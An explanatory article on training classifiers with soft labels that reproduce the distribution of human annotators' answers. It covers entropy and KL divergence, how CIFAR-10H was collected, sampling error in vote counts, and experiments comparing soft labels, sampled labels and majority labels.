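# Training classifiers to reproduce the distribution of human responses

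## Classifiers, labels and human disagreement

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as images or sentences, into a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which engineers usually train by adjusting them until their outputs fit the labels people have given to a large number of items. The usual procedure assumes one correct label per item, but people do not always agree. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a handwritten digit that some people may read as a 3 and others as a 5. Engineers can design a classifier to name a single digit for this image, normally the one that most people chose, or to output the proportions in which people would answer 3, 5 or something else. Predicting the proportions requires different training data and a different test of success.

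### What a classifier outputs

The last layer of the network produces one number per class, called a logit. A logit is only a score: it can be negative, and the scores need not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and qᵢ is its probability. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to 1. Suppose the only possible digits are 3, 5 and 8, with logits 1.79, 1.10 and 0. The exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, which sum to 10, so the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The *Softmax Regression* chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning explains that only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all three would not change the probabilities. The class with the largest logit always gets the largest probability, so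 someone who wants a single answer can take the top class and ignore the rest.

A classifier's output has the form of a distribution over answers, even when its training data contain only single answers. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) base their case in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* on this mismatch. They argue that the network can express a 60/30/10 split between answers, but the training data don't preserve it.

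### Training, fine-tuning and the two kinds of label

A network has many adjustable weights. During training, the program computes the network's output for each item in a batch, compares it with the item's target, and combines the differences into a single number, the loss. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the whole process many thousands of times.

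Fine-tuning starts with the weights of an already trained network, rather than random weights, and continues training on new data, often a much smaller set. For example, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained "specialist" networks for classes that are easy to confuse, such as types of mushroom. Each specialist started with the weights of a general network, which they modified slightly by training on data drawn half from the confusable classes and half from everything else. Wei and colleagues fine-tune on human responses in two stages. They start with a classifier that was not trained on such responses (the base model), fine-tune it on the pooled responses of many people to get the group model, and then fine-tune that on one person's responses to get the individual model.

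The target can be a hard label or a soft label. A hard label puts all the probability on one class, so "this is a 3" becomes (1, 0, 0) for the classes 3, 5 and 8. A soft label spreads the probability over several classes. Suppose ten people look at the ambiguous digit, and six answer 3, three answer 5 and one answers 8. A designer can use their response distribution, p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), as a soft label. If the designer keeps only the majority label, the target is (1, 0, 0), the same as for a digit that all ten people read as a 3, so the labels no longer show that people disagreed about the ambiguous digit.

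### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Three quantities from information theory describe how spread out a distribution is and how far a classifier is from matching it. All three are based on a measure of surprise that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. Dive into Deep Learning's *Information Theory* explains this measure at length. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log p, which is zero when the outcome is certain and increases as the outcome becomes less likely. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

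Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

For the ambiguous digit, an answer of 3 has a surprise of 0.51 nats, an answer of 5 has 1.20 and an answer of 8 has 2.30. Weighting these by how often they occur gives an entropy of about 0.90 nats. If all ten people agreed, the entropy would be zero. If their answers split evenly among the three classes, it would reach its maximum of log 3, or about 1.10. By this measure the digit is much nearer to an even split than to agreement, although a clear majority reads it as a 3.

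Cross-entropy is the usual training loss. It takes the frequencies from the target p but the surprise from the model's probabilities q:

H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

A confident model might assign probabilities of 0.9 to the label 3 and 0.05 each to 5 and 8. Its surprisal is then 0.105 nats when a person answers 3 and 3.00 nats when a person answers 5 or 8. Since 60 percent of the answers are 3 and 40 percent are 5 or 8, the average is 1.26 nats.

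Part of that figure is no fault of the model, because the answers themselves vary. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is what remains after subtracting the target's own entropy:

D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ) = H(p, q) − H(p)

For the confident model, the KL divergence is 1.26 − 0.90 = 0.36 nats. It is never negative and is zero only when the model's distribution equals the target. Training cannot change the entropy of the human answers, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. The order of the two distributions matters. Exchanging p and q in the example gives 0.24 nats instead of 0.36.

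The choice of label changes which prediction has the lowest loss, as three possible outputs for the same digit show:

| Model's probabilities for 3, 5 and 8 | Loss with the hard label (1, 0, 0) | Loss with the soft label (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | KL divergence from the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.11 | 1.26 | 0.36 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.20 |

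The confident output scores best of the three against the hard label, and an even more confident one would score better. It scores worst against the soft label, behind even the model that divides its probability equally and so gives no information about the digit.

### Why people disagree

Some human uncertainty comes from the item being labeled. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, list noisy images and partly hidden objects among its origins. They also found disagreement about simple images when they had about six people re-label each image in a sample from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. People disagreed on around 40 percent of the images, though their most common answer differed from the original label on only about 3 percent.

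Categories can also overlap, so an annotator can reasonably choose a label other than the official one. The labels in LabelMe, a collection of photographs, include "street", "inside city" and "tall building", and many places fit all three. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) shows one photograph officially labelled "inside city" that two of three annotators called "tall building", and another officially labelled "street" that every annotator called "inside city".

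People also disagree because they understand the question differently. One task in language processing is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In an example from a survey by Uma and colleagues, a boy laughs as he reaches for a balloon, and the question is whether it follows that he plays with it. A strict reader will say no, while a more relaxed one will say yes. Annotators of medical texts similarly could not agree whether certain sentences described the cause of a disease or a side effect, and experts were no more consistent than novices in making the distinction.

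Annotators' backgrounds also matter for some questions. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews evidence that community members label gang-related language differently from academic annotators, and that political and racial attitudes correlate with judgments of toxicity. It also reports that demographic traits do not consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, such as rating how similar two words are. A person's group is therefore a poor predictor of their answers in general.

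Finally, people sometimes lose attention or click the wrong button. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences only, excluding errors. That distinction is sound in principle but hard to apply, since nobody can tell from a 60/30/10 split whether the one person who answered 8 saw an 8 or misclicked. Pavlovic and colleagues use the term for any item without unanimous agreement, and this broader sense fits what a dataset records.

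Disagreement between people is also different from one person's uncertainty, which may lead them to label the same digit 3 today and 5 tomorrow. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25 percent of the time. A split vote may therefore reflect individual uncertainty rather than firm opposing views, and one answer from each person is not enough to tell which.

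### From error to information

The older approach treats disagreement as error about a single true answer. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) deals with patient records, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient. Its model assumes that each item has one true category and that each observer has a table of error rates, which lists how often they report each category for a given true category. Both the true categories and the error rates are unknown at the start, so the algorithm estimates each from the other in turn until the estimates stop changing much.

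The result can differ from a vote. In a worked example, Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, take two categories, the first of which accounts for only 20 percent of items. Two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. But the first two often report category 1 when the truth is 2 (40 and 30 percent of the time), whereas the third reports category 2 for only 10 percent of items that truly belong to category 1. Multiplying the prevalence of each category by the probability of the three answers gives:

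- Category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- Category 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The probability of category 1 is then only 0.11, despite its two votes out of three.

Treating disagreement as error works well when there is one right answer. Uma and colleagues describe a task in which people decide whether a phrase in a text refers to something new or already mentioned. Majority votes matched the expert labels 89.5 percent of the time, and labels from the Dawid–Skene model matched them 98.1 percent of the time. Anyone who rejects the error view has to explain results like these.

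Requiring a model to pick one answer causes trouble when an item has several acceptable ones, because the others are counted as mistakes. Uma and colleagues collect evidence that such items are common. Even in part-of-speech tagging, annotators disagreed over whether "stone" in "stone lion" is a noun or an adjective, and more detailed guidelines did not remove hard cases like this. When people judged what follows from a sentence, a statistical model that allowed several peaks in the distribution of judgments predicted unseen judgments better than a model with one peak. The disagreement therefore had a recurring structure that pure noise would not produce.

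Soft labels came into wide use through distillation, a way to compress a large network into a small one that at first had nothing to do with human opinion. Hinton and colleagues trained the small network (the "student") on the output probabilities of the large one (the "teacher") because they reasoned that the probabilities of wrong answers contain information. For example, one handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while another 2 might get the reverse. These probabilities show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but they are too small to affect the loss much. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, so the small probabilities have more effect on the loss.

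On MNIST, the large network made 67 test errors and a small network with ordinary training made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft outputs. In a further test, the small network's training images included no 3s. After a single bias term was corrected, it still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities that the large network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

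In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) replaced the teacher network used in distillation with human labels from CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that were each labeled by many people. They pointed out that distillation does not guarantee that the similarities a network has learned are the right ones, and that human responses offer a standard to compare them with. Two years later, Uma and colleagues connected distillation to the view that disagreement is a signal. Plank then divided the field into those who resolve variation, by voting or filtering out contested items, and those who embrace it. She also noticed that most papers proposing new methods for learning from disagreement still, oddly, tested them against a single correct label.

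Singh and colleagues go further and argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the response distribution is itself the correct target, not an estimate of something else. The disagreement must be legitimate because a distribution full of annotators' mistakes is a poor target for anything except predicting those mistakes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. Their statistical framework in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* allows for both a shared truth and individual truths, and includes a diagnostic for which of the two better describes a given task.

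Whether a response distribution is the right target for a task depends partly on what the classifier is for. Researchers need experiments to find out how training on such a distribution changes the classifier's outputs, and how far that change carries over to images, questions and tasks outside the training data.

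## Turning human answers into a training target

Training a classifier to reproduce human disagreement first requires many people's answers to the same items. Peterson, Battleday and their co-authors collected such answers to build CIFAR-10H, the dataset of human labels that they used in place of a teacher network's outputs. Their procedure shows most of the decisions involved.

### Collecting CIFAR-10H

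Peterson and colleagues started with the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs. The test set has 1,000 images for each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, which helped because people make so few errors on sharp photographs of clearly different objects that a modest number of answers would show hardly any variation. CIFAR-10 also has more borderline cases than collections whose curators kept only good examples of each class. People still agreed on most of the images, and about 30 percent of the images account for most of the uncertainty.

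The researchers recruited 2,571 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. After some practice, each person classified 200 images, 20 from each class, by clicking one of ten labels arranged around the image. The instructions asked people to be quick and accurate but set no time limit. Label positions differed between participants, so a habit of clicking in one place would not favor one class. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) reports that participants saw the images enlarged to 160 by 160 pixels. A session took about 15 minutes and paid $1.50, so wages totaled roughly $3,900.

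To catch careless participants, the researchers included an obvious image after every 20 trials. They removed the 14 people who got fewer than 75 percent of these right. The other 2,557 people gave 200 answers each, for a total of 511,400 judgments, or about 51 per image (range 47 to 63).

Obvious images are a good test because people who mislabel them are probably not paying attention, whereas an unusual label for an ambiguous image may be a sincere reading. Screening people by their agreement with the official labels is riskier, since it can remove the disagreement the dataset is meant to record. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) collected new labels for 1,000 of the same images and excluded nobody for low accuracy alone. Their participants' first choice matched the official label about 84 percent of the time, compared with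 95 percent in CIFAR-10H. Looser screening may explain part of that gap, but Collins and colleagues had also deliberately chosen mostly difficult images.

The last steps are counting and normalizing. If n_c people choose class c and N people answer in total, the target for that class is:

p_c = n_c / N

If 46 of 51 people call an image a bird and 5 call it an airplane, the target is 0.90 for bird, 0.10 for airplane and zero for the other eight classes. Those zeros are too certain, because a larger group might include someone who picks one of those classes. Some designers therefore add a small constant, called a pseudo-count, to each class's count before normalizing.

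*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) defines the target as the probability that a random member of a given population chooses a label, given the guidelines, the context and the set of labels. Changing any of these can change the target. For example, CIFAR-10H offered no "not sure" button, so people who could not recognize a blurry image had to guess.

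### Sampling error

A few votes can misrepresent what a population thinks. Suppose 90 percent of people would call an image a bird and 10 percent would call it an airplane. Six randomly chosen people would all say "bird" about 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶), and their votes would show no disagreement. Fifty people would all say "bird" about 0.5 percent of the time.

The table shows how the estimates for this image improve with more votes. The third column gives the standard error, which is the typical distance between the share of "airplane" votes in a sample and the true 10 percent. The last column gives the average entropy calculated from the votes. The entropy for the whole population is 0.325 nats.

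| Votes | Chance that all votes agree | Standard error of the 10% share | Average entropy of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 17 points | 0.172 |
| 6 | 53% | 12 points | 0.233 |
| 10 | 35% | 9 points | 0.267 |
| 20 | 12% | 7 points | 0.298 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4 points | 0.315 |

When Pavlovic and colleagues had MNIST images re-labeled, each image got only about six votes. A larger group would probably disagree about some of the digits whose votes were unanimous.

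The entropy column is too low in every row, and adding more items would not fix this because the error does not average out. For example, an image that divides people 50/50 has a true entropy of 0.69 nats, the maximum for two classes. Two votes will agree half the time, which gives an entropy of zero, and split half the time, which gives 0.69. The average is 0.35, half the true value. In general, a sample that is more lopsided than the population underestimates the entropy by more than a sample that is more even overestimates it. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that the average error is never positive and is approximately −(K − 1)/2N nats, where K is the number of possible classes and N is the number of votes.

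This matters most for datasets with many classes and few votes. Inoshita studied GoEmotions, a collection of comments with an average of 3.41 annotators each, and estimated the lowest error rate any classifier could reach on it. With seven emotion classes, the estimate was 25.8 percent when calculated directly from the vote counts and 39.1 percent with a method designed for small samples. The same classifier could therefore seem to have plenty of room for improvement or almost none, depending on the estimator.

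### The ceiling on a measured match

Sampling error also prevents a perfect model from getting a perfect score. Suppose a model outputs the population's exact distribution p, and researchers compare it with the distribution p̂ that they calculated from N votes. The cross-entropy between the votes and the model averages out to H(p), while the entropy of the votes is on average too low. The KL divergence is the difference between the two:

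average D(p̂‖p) = H(p) − average H(p̂) ≈ (K − 1)/2N

For the bird image, a perfect model would have an average KL divergence of 0.092 nats with six votes and 0.010 with fifty.

Researchers can also estimate this limit directly by asking a second group of people. ChaosNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs for which 100 people each judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards the other. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020) introduced the dataset and compared these answers with those of 100 different people on random samples of 200 items. The KL divergence between the two groups' answers was far below 0.1, which is consistent with the formula's value of about 0.02 for three classes when both groups contribute sampling error.

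When each item has few votes, even a perfect model's entropy correlation with them will be below 1. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, drew small samples from the 100 votes per item in ChaosNLI and compared their entropy with that of the full set. The correlation was 0.44 with 3 votes, 0.74 with 10 and 0.85 with 20. A model that reproduced the 100-vote distributions exactly would therefore score only 0.44 on a dataset with 3 votes per item. The true maximums are slightly lower, because the sampled votes were also part of the full set.

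The same effect appears when Kohli tests models against votes from new people. For a model trained on soft labels, the entropy correlation was 0.643 with all 100 votes as the reference, and 0.577 when the model trained on 80 people's votes and the other 20 were the reference. The correlation for a model trained on hard labels also fell, from 0.487 to 0.425, so the noisier reference probably explains most of the drop.

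*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses a more general formula for average ratings, based on the intraclass correlation. This is the share of variance in the averages that comes from real differences between items rather than noise between raters. Its square root is the ceiling, the highest expected correlation for an ideal model, so a share of 0.64 gives a ceiling of 0.8. A real model can occasionally exceed the ceiling by chance in a finite dataset. Inoshita treats such a result as a warning that someone has underestimated the ceiling, leaked test answers into the training data or compared scores from different procedures.

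The number of votes needed per item depends on what the designer wants to match. Kohli trained models with different numbers of votes per item and compared their improvements over hard labels. Ten votes gave 91 percent of the improvement in KL divergence that 100 votes gave, but only 74 percent of the improvement in entropy correlation, which leveled off only at 20 to 50 votes. This is probably because KL divergence depends mainly on the share of the most popular class, which a few votes can estimate well, while entropy also depends on the smaller shares. Adding pseudo-counts to ten votes made the KL divergence almost the same as with 100 votes (0.137 compared with 0.136), but did not significantly improve the entropy correlation. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) also studies how the number of votes affects the trained network, using 5 to 50 votes per image.

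Kohli kept the set of items fixed, so these figures do not show whether a limited budget should go to more items or more votes. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) addresses the narrower problem of comparing two models, and finds that fewer items with as many as 100 responses each can give more reproducible results.

### Ways of asking

CIFAR-10H annotators had to choose exactly one class for each image. Forced choices are fast, at a median of about 1.8 seconds per image, and easy to count, but they record only disagreement between people, not each person's own uncertainty. Collins and colleagues give an extreme example in which every annotator is 51 percent sure of one class and 49 percent sure of another. They all choose the first class, so the labels look unanimous.

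Collins and colleagues asked people for probabilities instead. They recruited 248 participants, and about six judged each image. Each participant named the most probable class and gave it a probability from 0 to 100. They could do the same for a second class, and they ticked any classes the image definitely did not show. The researchers then spread the remaining probability over the classes the participant had not ruled out. For example, someone who gave 70 percent to truck and 20 percent to automobile left 10 percent for the other classes not ruled out.

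These labels needed about an eighth as many people per image as CIFAR-10H, and their entropies had a correlation of 0.596 with CIFAR-10H's. They took about twice as much working time, though. Six answers at a median of 32 seconds each took about 192 seconds, while CIFAR-10H's 51 clicks at 1.8 seconds each take about 92.

The stated numbers are also hard to interpret. The instructions asked participants to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might respond, so "70 percent" may be partly a forecast of the vote. One person's "50 percent" may mean something different from another's, and Pavlovic and colleagues cite research showing that people are poor at putting numbers on their own confidence. The exact numbers may also add little to training. When Collins and colleagues kept only each person's two most likely classes and gave them equal weight, the trained models had a cross-entropy of 1.300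 against CIFAR-10H labels, compared with 1.281 for the full answers, a difference well within the margin of error. *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) proposes a compromise that requires less annotation, adding a single extra piece of information to each hard label.

People can also select every label they find reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this format with forced choice for questions such as whether a text is toxic. Forced choice gives a 50/50 split both when half the people are certain that a comment is toxic and half are certain that it is not, and when everyone finds both answers reasonable and picks one at random. Letting people select all reasonable answers distinguishes the two cases.

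Guerdan and colleagues relate the two formats by O = F(Eθ), where O is the distribution of forced-choice answers and θ is the distribution of the sets of labels that people would endorse if they answered carefully. The table E gives the probabilities of lapses in attention, and F gives the probabilities that someone who accepts several labels will choose each of them when forced to pick one. O depends on all three, and the votes alone are not enough to separate them.

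If people can select several labels, someone who ticks both "3" and "5" does not indicate which is more likely, so the designer has to decide how to divide the weight. People also tend to tick the first plausible option and give less thought to the rest, so Pavlovic and colleagues asked for "yes", "no" or "unsure" on each digit separately.

### One target per image or per class

Peterson and colleagues tested whether a classifier needs dozens of votes for every image or needs only information about which classes people tend to confuse. They averaged the human answers over all the images in each class, so every image of a cat had the same target, with some of the probability on "dog", one of the classes that people most often confuse with cats. Each average is based on about 51,000 votes and has almost no sampling error, but it doesn't show which cats look like dogs.

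The researchers fine-tuned eight types of network on each kind of target and measured the cross-entropy against human answers for images outside the training set. Per-image targets did better than class averages for all eight. With DenseNet, for example, the cross-entropy was 0.59 after fine-tuning on hard labels, 0.39 with class averages and 0.32 with per-image targets. With Wide ResNet, the figures were 0.42, 0.36 and 0.27. Across the eight networks, class averages gave about 40 to 74 percent of the improvement over hard labels that per-image targets gave. Much of the benefit therefore comes from knowing which classes are similar, and the rest requires votes on individual images.

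Designers with few votes per item can combine the two. Inoshita's method first learns the common patterns of disagreement across the dataset, then adjusts the estimate for each item using that item's votes. It allows for several patterns because some items are nearly unanimous and others are split, and a single average would describe neither well.

### What the distribution represents

Even a very large number of votes would not settle whether a classifier should learn their distribution. Singh and colleagues argue that it should wherever people legitimately disagree, and for such cases they reject the older view that votes are noisy measurements of a single truth. They point out that disagreement persists even among experts, and that people's backgrounds affect what they consider polite.

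Sampling error weakens the literal version of Singh and colleagues' claim. One of their datasets averages 6.7 politeness ratings per text, which is too few to be the truth about a population's opinion. They also describe the votes as an estimate of the probability of each label, and a better one than any single vote. It is easier to defend the claim that the correct target is the distribution in the whole population, which the votes estimate.

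Peterson and colleagues use the votes for a different reason. They want to know the true probability of each class given an image, and they treat human answers as the best available estimate. That reasoning depends on whether people's answers match the true probabilities, which varies from case to case.

Suppose someone writes a 7 that seven out of ten readers take for a 1 and the other three read correctly. The true digit is the one the writer meant, and MNIST's original labels come from the writing process rather than from readers. A target of 0.7 for 1 and 0.3 for 7 is therefore wrong for a machine that sorts mail, though it would suit a program that warns people about unclear handwriting. Treating the votes as evidence of one true digit is better for sorting mail, but it may still give the wrong answer. A majority vote returns 1, and a Dawid–Skene model would return 7 only if it had learned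 from other items that these readers often mistake 7s for 1s.

Matters of taste have no underlying fact to discover, such as what a writer intended. If 60 percent of people find an email polite and 40 percent do not, asking a thousand more people will only measure that split more precisely. A model with one true answer per email has to treat the minority's answers as mistakes. The distribution of answers is the better target here, although it depends on who answered and includes some misclicks.

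Both approaches struggle with a factual question that most people get wrong. A slow worm is a legless lizard that looks like a snake, and perhaps 80 percent of people would call it a snake. A classifier trained on the distribution would give "snake" a probability of 80 percent, and one trained on the majority label would give it 100 percent. A Dawid–Skene model can favor the minority's answer when the minority has been more reliable on other items. But the standard version assumes that people err independently, and here the animal's appearance misleads most of them in the same way.

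Singh and colleagues could fairly reply that their argument does not cover disagreement about a slow worm, because that disagreement is not legitimate. But an 80/20 split about a slow worm looks exactly like an 80/20 split about politeness, and telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as a biologist's identification. Statistical corrections help only with some kinds of error. Inoshita, for instance, models annotators as sometimes giving random answers. This can reduce the effect of careless clicks, but it would not correct a mistake that most people share.

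### Calibration to people and to outcomes

The same distinction applies to calibration. A classifier's probabilities can match how often people choose each class or how often each class is correct. For example, a classifier may give some handwritten digits a 70 percent probability of being a 1 and a 30 percent probability of being a 7. Across all such digits, it is calibrated to people if 70 percent of readers' answers are 1, and calibrated to outcomes if 70 percent of the writers meant 1. If only half of the writers meant 1, a classifier that matches the readers will be overconfident about what the writers meant.

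*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a case in which human votes overstate how uncertain the correct class is. The creators of CIFAR-10 found photographs by searching the internet for the name of each class, then shrank them. The official labels therefore draw on information from the full-size photographs, while the participants in CIFAR-10H saw only the shrunken versions, enlarged but still missing the lost detail. Ushio and colleagues grouped the ten classes into animals and vehicles and calculated the lowest possible error rate as if the human votes were the true probabilities. The result was higher than the 0.05 percent error rate that an existing neural network had already achieved. The votes may still be a good record of how people see these small images.

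Calibration of either kind is also a weak requirement. Ushio and colleagues give the example of two equally common classes that are easy to tell apart. A classifier that gives both classes 50 percent for every item is perfectly calibrated to outcomes but provides no information about which class an item belongs to. Likewise, a classifier that gives every photograph of a cat the average human answer for cats is calibrated to people across all the cat photographs, even if it is too uncertain about most of them and too confident about the few that look like dogs.

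## The training objective and what it does to the network

Training reduces the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and each image's target, which is the distribution of human responses to that image. The gradient of this loss has a simple form that shows why a soft label can make a network less confident and why a network can learn human proportions from single answers.

### The gradient of the soft-label loss

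The cross-entropy H(p, q) and the KL divergence D(p‖q) differ only by the entropy of the human answers, H(p), which training cannot change. They therefore have the same gradient, which is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each logit. The logarithm of the softmax formula is

log qᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Because the target probabilities sum to 1, substituting this into the cross-entropy gives

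H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The slope of the first term with respect to zₖ is −pₖ. The slope of the second is exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is qₖ. The gradient is therefore

∂H(p, q)/∂zₖ = qₖ − pₖ

The gradient of the loss with respect to each class's logit is the network's probability for that class minus the share of people who chose it. Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the logits of classes with too much probability and raises the logits of those with too little.

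For the ambiguous digit, the human answers are p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for 3, 5 and 8. If a network outputs q = (0.9, 0.07, 0.03), the gradient with respect to the logits is (0.3, −0.23, −0.07) with the soft label, so training lowers the logit for 3. With the majority label (1, 0, 0), the gradient is (−0.1, 0.07, 0.03), so training raises that logit. Subtracting each gradient once from the logits would change the probability of 3 from 0.90 to 0.85 with the soft label and to 0.91 with the majority label.

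Training adjusts the weights rather than the logits directly. The program multiplies q − p by the slopes of the logits with respect to each weight. All images share the same weights, so a step that corrects the output for one image also changes the outputs for others.

The gradient for the majority label reaches zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which would require an infinite gap between logits. For the soft label, it reaches zero when the logit for 3 is 0.69 above the logit for 5 and 1.79 above the logit for 8. If everyone gives the same answer, however, the soft label is identical to the majority label, and training still pushes the network towards certainty.

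Near the optimum, q and p are almost equal, so rounding can erase the difference q − p. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, offers more accurate formulas and describes an experiment in which rounding errors moved a network away from a teacher it initially matched exactly. Amos tested the arithmetic, not full training runs, so it is unknown how much the problem matters in practice for human labels.

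### Training on one answer at a time

Suppose the program draws a single person's answer y from p and uses it as a hard label. The loss is −log q_y, and its average over possible answers is

E[−log q_y] = Σₖ pₖ(−log qₖ) = H(p, q)

The average loss is the soft-label loss. The gradient for one answer is q − e_y, where e_y is the hard label with a 1 for class y. Since the average of e_y is p, the average gradient is q − p. For the ambiguous digit:

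| Answer | Share of people | Gradient for 3, 5 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.1, 0.07, 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.9, −0.93, 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.9, 0.07, −0.97 |
| Weighted average | | 0.3, −0.23, −0.07 |

A network trained on individual people's answers still learns their distribution. If a dataset lists the same image of a digit ten times, labeled 3 six times, 5 three times and 8 once, the total loss is exactly ten times the loss on one copy with the soft label 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the same predictions minimize both.

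Single answers do add noise. The output q is the same whichever answer the program draws, so all the variation comes from e_y. Its entry for class k is 1 with probability pₖ and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of pₖ(1 − pₖ). Two entries can never both be 1, so their covariance is −pⱼpₖ. In matrix form:

Cov(q − e_y) = Diag(p) − ppᵀ

Diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ contains the product of every pair of probabilities. For the digit, the variances are 0.24, 0.21 and 0.09, which total 0.54, while the squared length of the average gradient is only 0.15. A single answer therefore gives a poor estimate of the right direction, and the noise averages out only over many steps. An image that everyone labels the same way produces no noise.

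The equivalence does not hold for majority labels, because the network learns how often a majority chooses each class. If 60 percent of people prefer one of two answers, a majority of 11 people will choose that answer about 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 people will choose it about 98 percent of the time. Asking more people therefore makes the training labels more one-sided, even though opinion has not changed.

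*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyzes a simple two-class model trained either on every annotator's answer or on the majority label. The analysis assumes that annotators answer independently and share one linear rule, and the main results also assume normally distributed inputs. With m answers per item, training on every answer gives calibrated probabilities, and the variance in the estimated direction of the class boundary falls as 1/m. With majority labels, that variance falls only as 1/√m, and the classifier is overconfident because its weights are too large by a factor that grows as √m.

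Majority labels can be the safer choice for locating a boundary when the assumed model is wrong, for example because annotators follow different response curves. In that case, collecting more answers per item stops reducing the variance when training on every answer but continues to reduce it when training on majority labels. Training on majority labels still does not reproduce the proportions of answers.

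The equivalence also depends on averaging over many answers. If each image has only one answer, reused throughout training, the averaging has to happen across similar images. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies this case for logistic regression with normally distributed inputs, where only a few features matter. When there are more examples than features, the classifier with the lowest training loss is the true one if the labels are the exact probabilities, but a different one if each example has a single sampled answer. For ordinary gradient descent, the extra error is at least of order (d − 1)/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of examples.

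### Soft labels and sampled votes on CIFAR-10H

In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested whether the equivalence holds in a deep network. They trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, from random weights for 200 epochs (passes through the training images). Each run used 80 percent of the 10,000 CIFAR-10H images for training and the rest for evaluation.

Soft-label training used the whole response distribution at every step. Label sampling drew one answer per image from that distribution at the start of each epoch. A method the researchers call multipass shuffled each image's actual votes and used the next one each epoch, so every vote appeared once before the list repeated. They also trained networks on majority labels, and with label smoothing and mixup, two methods that create soft labels without asking more people.

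The main measure was the cross-entropy against human responses, called soft negative log-likelihood in the paper. The table gives averages over ten runs with different random seeds, or five for multipass and the shuffled control. The entropy correlation is a rank correlation.

| Training method | Cross-entropy | Accuracy | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.510 | 86.9% | 0.391 |
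| Label sampling | 0.505 | 87.0% | 0.395 |
| Multipass | 0.494 | 87.1% | 0.400 |
| Majority label | 0.728 | 85.7% | 0.290 |
| Label smoothing | 0.626 | 85.9% | 0.212 |
| Mixup | 0.553 | 88.2% | 0.250 |
| Sampling from shuffled distributions | 2.297 | 12.0% | −0.006 |

Soft labels and label sampling gave almost the same results, as the proof predicts. Their cross-entropies differed by 0.004, while the standard deviation between runs was more than 0.02. Both did much better than majority labels on every measure except accuracy, where the gap was small.

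For the shuffled control, the researchers gave each image the response distribution of another image. The cross-entropy is close to log 10, or 2.303, the score of a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability. No output can do much better when the labels are unrelated to the images. But this control shuffles the images' classes as well as the disagreement about them. Shuffling distributions only among images with the same majority label would have better tested whether each image's own pattern of disagreement matters.

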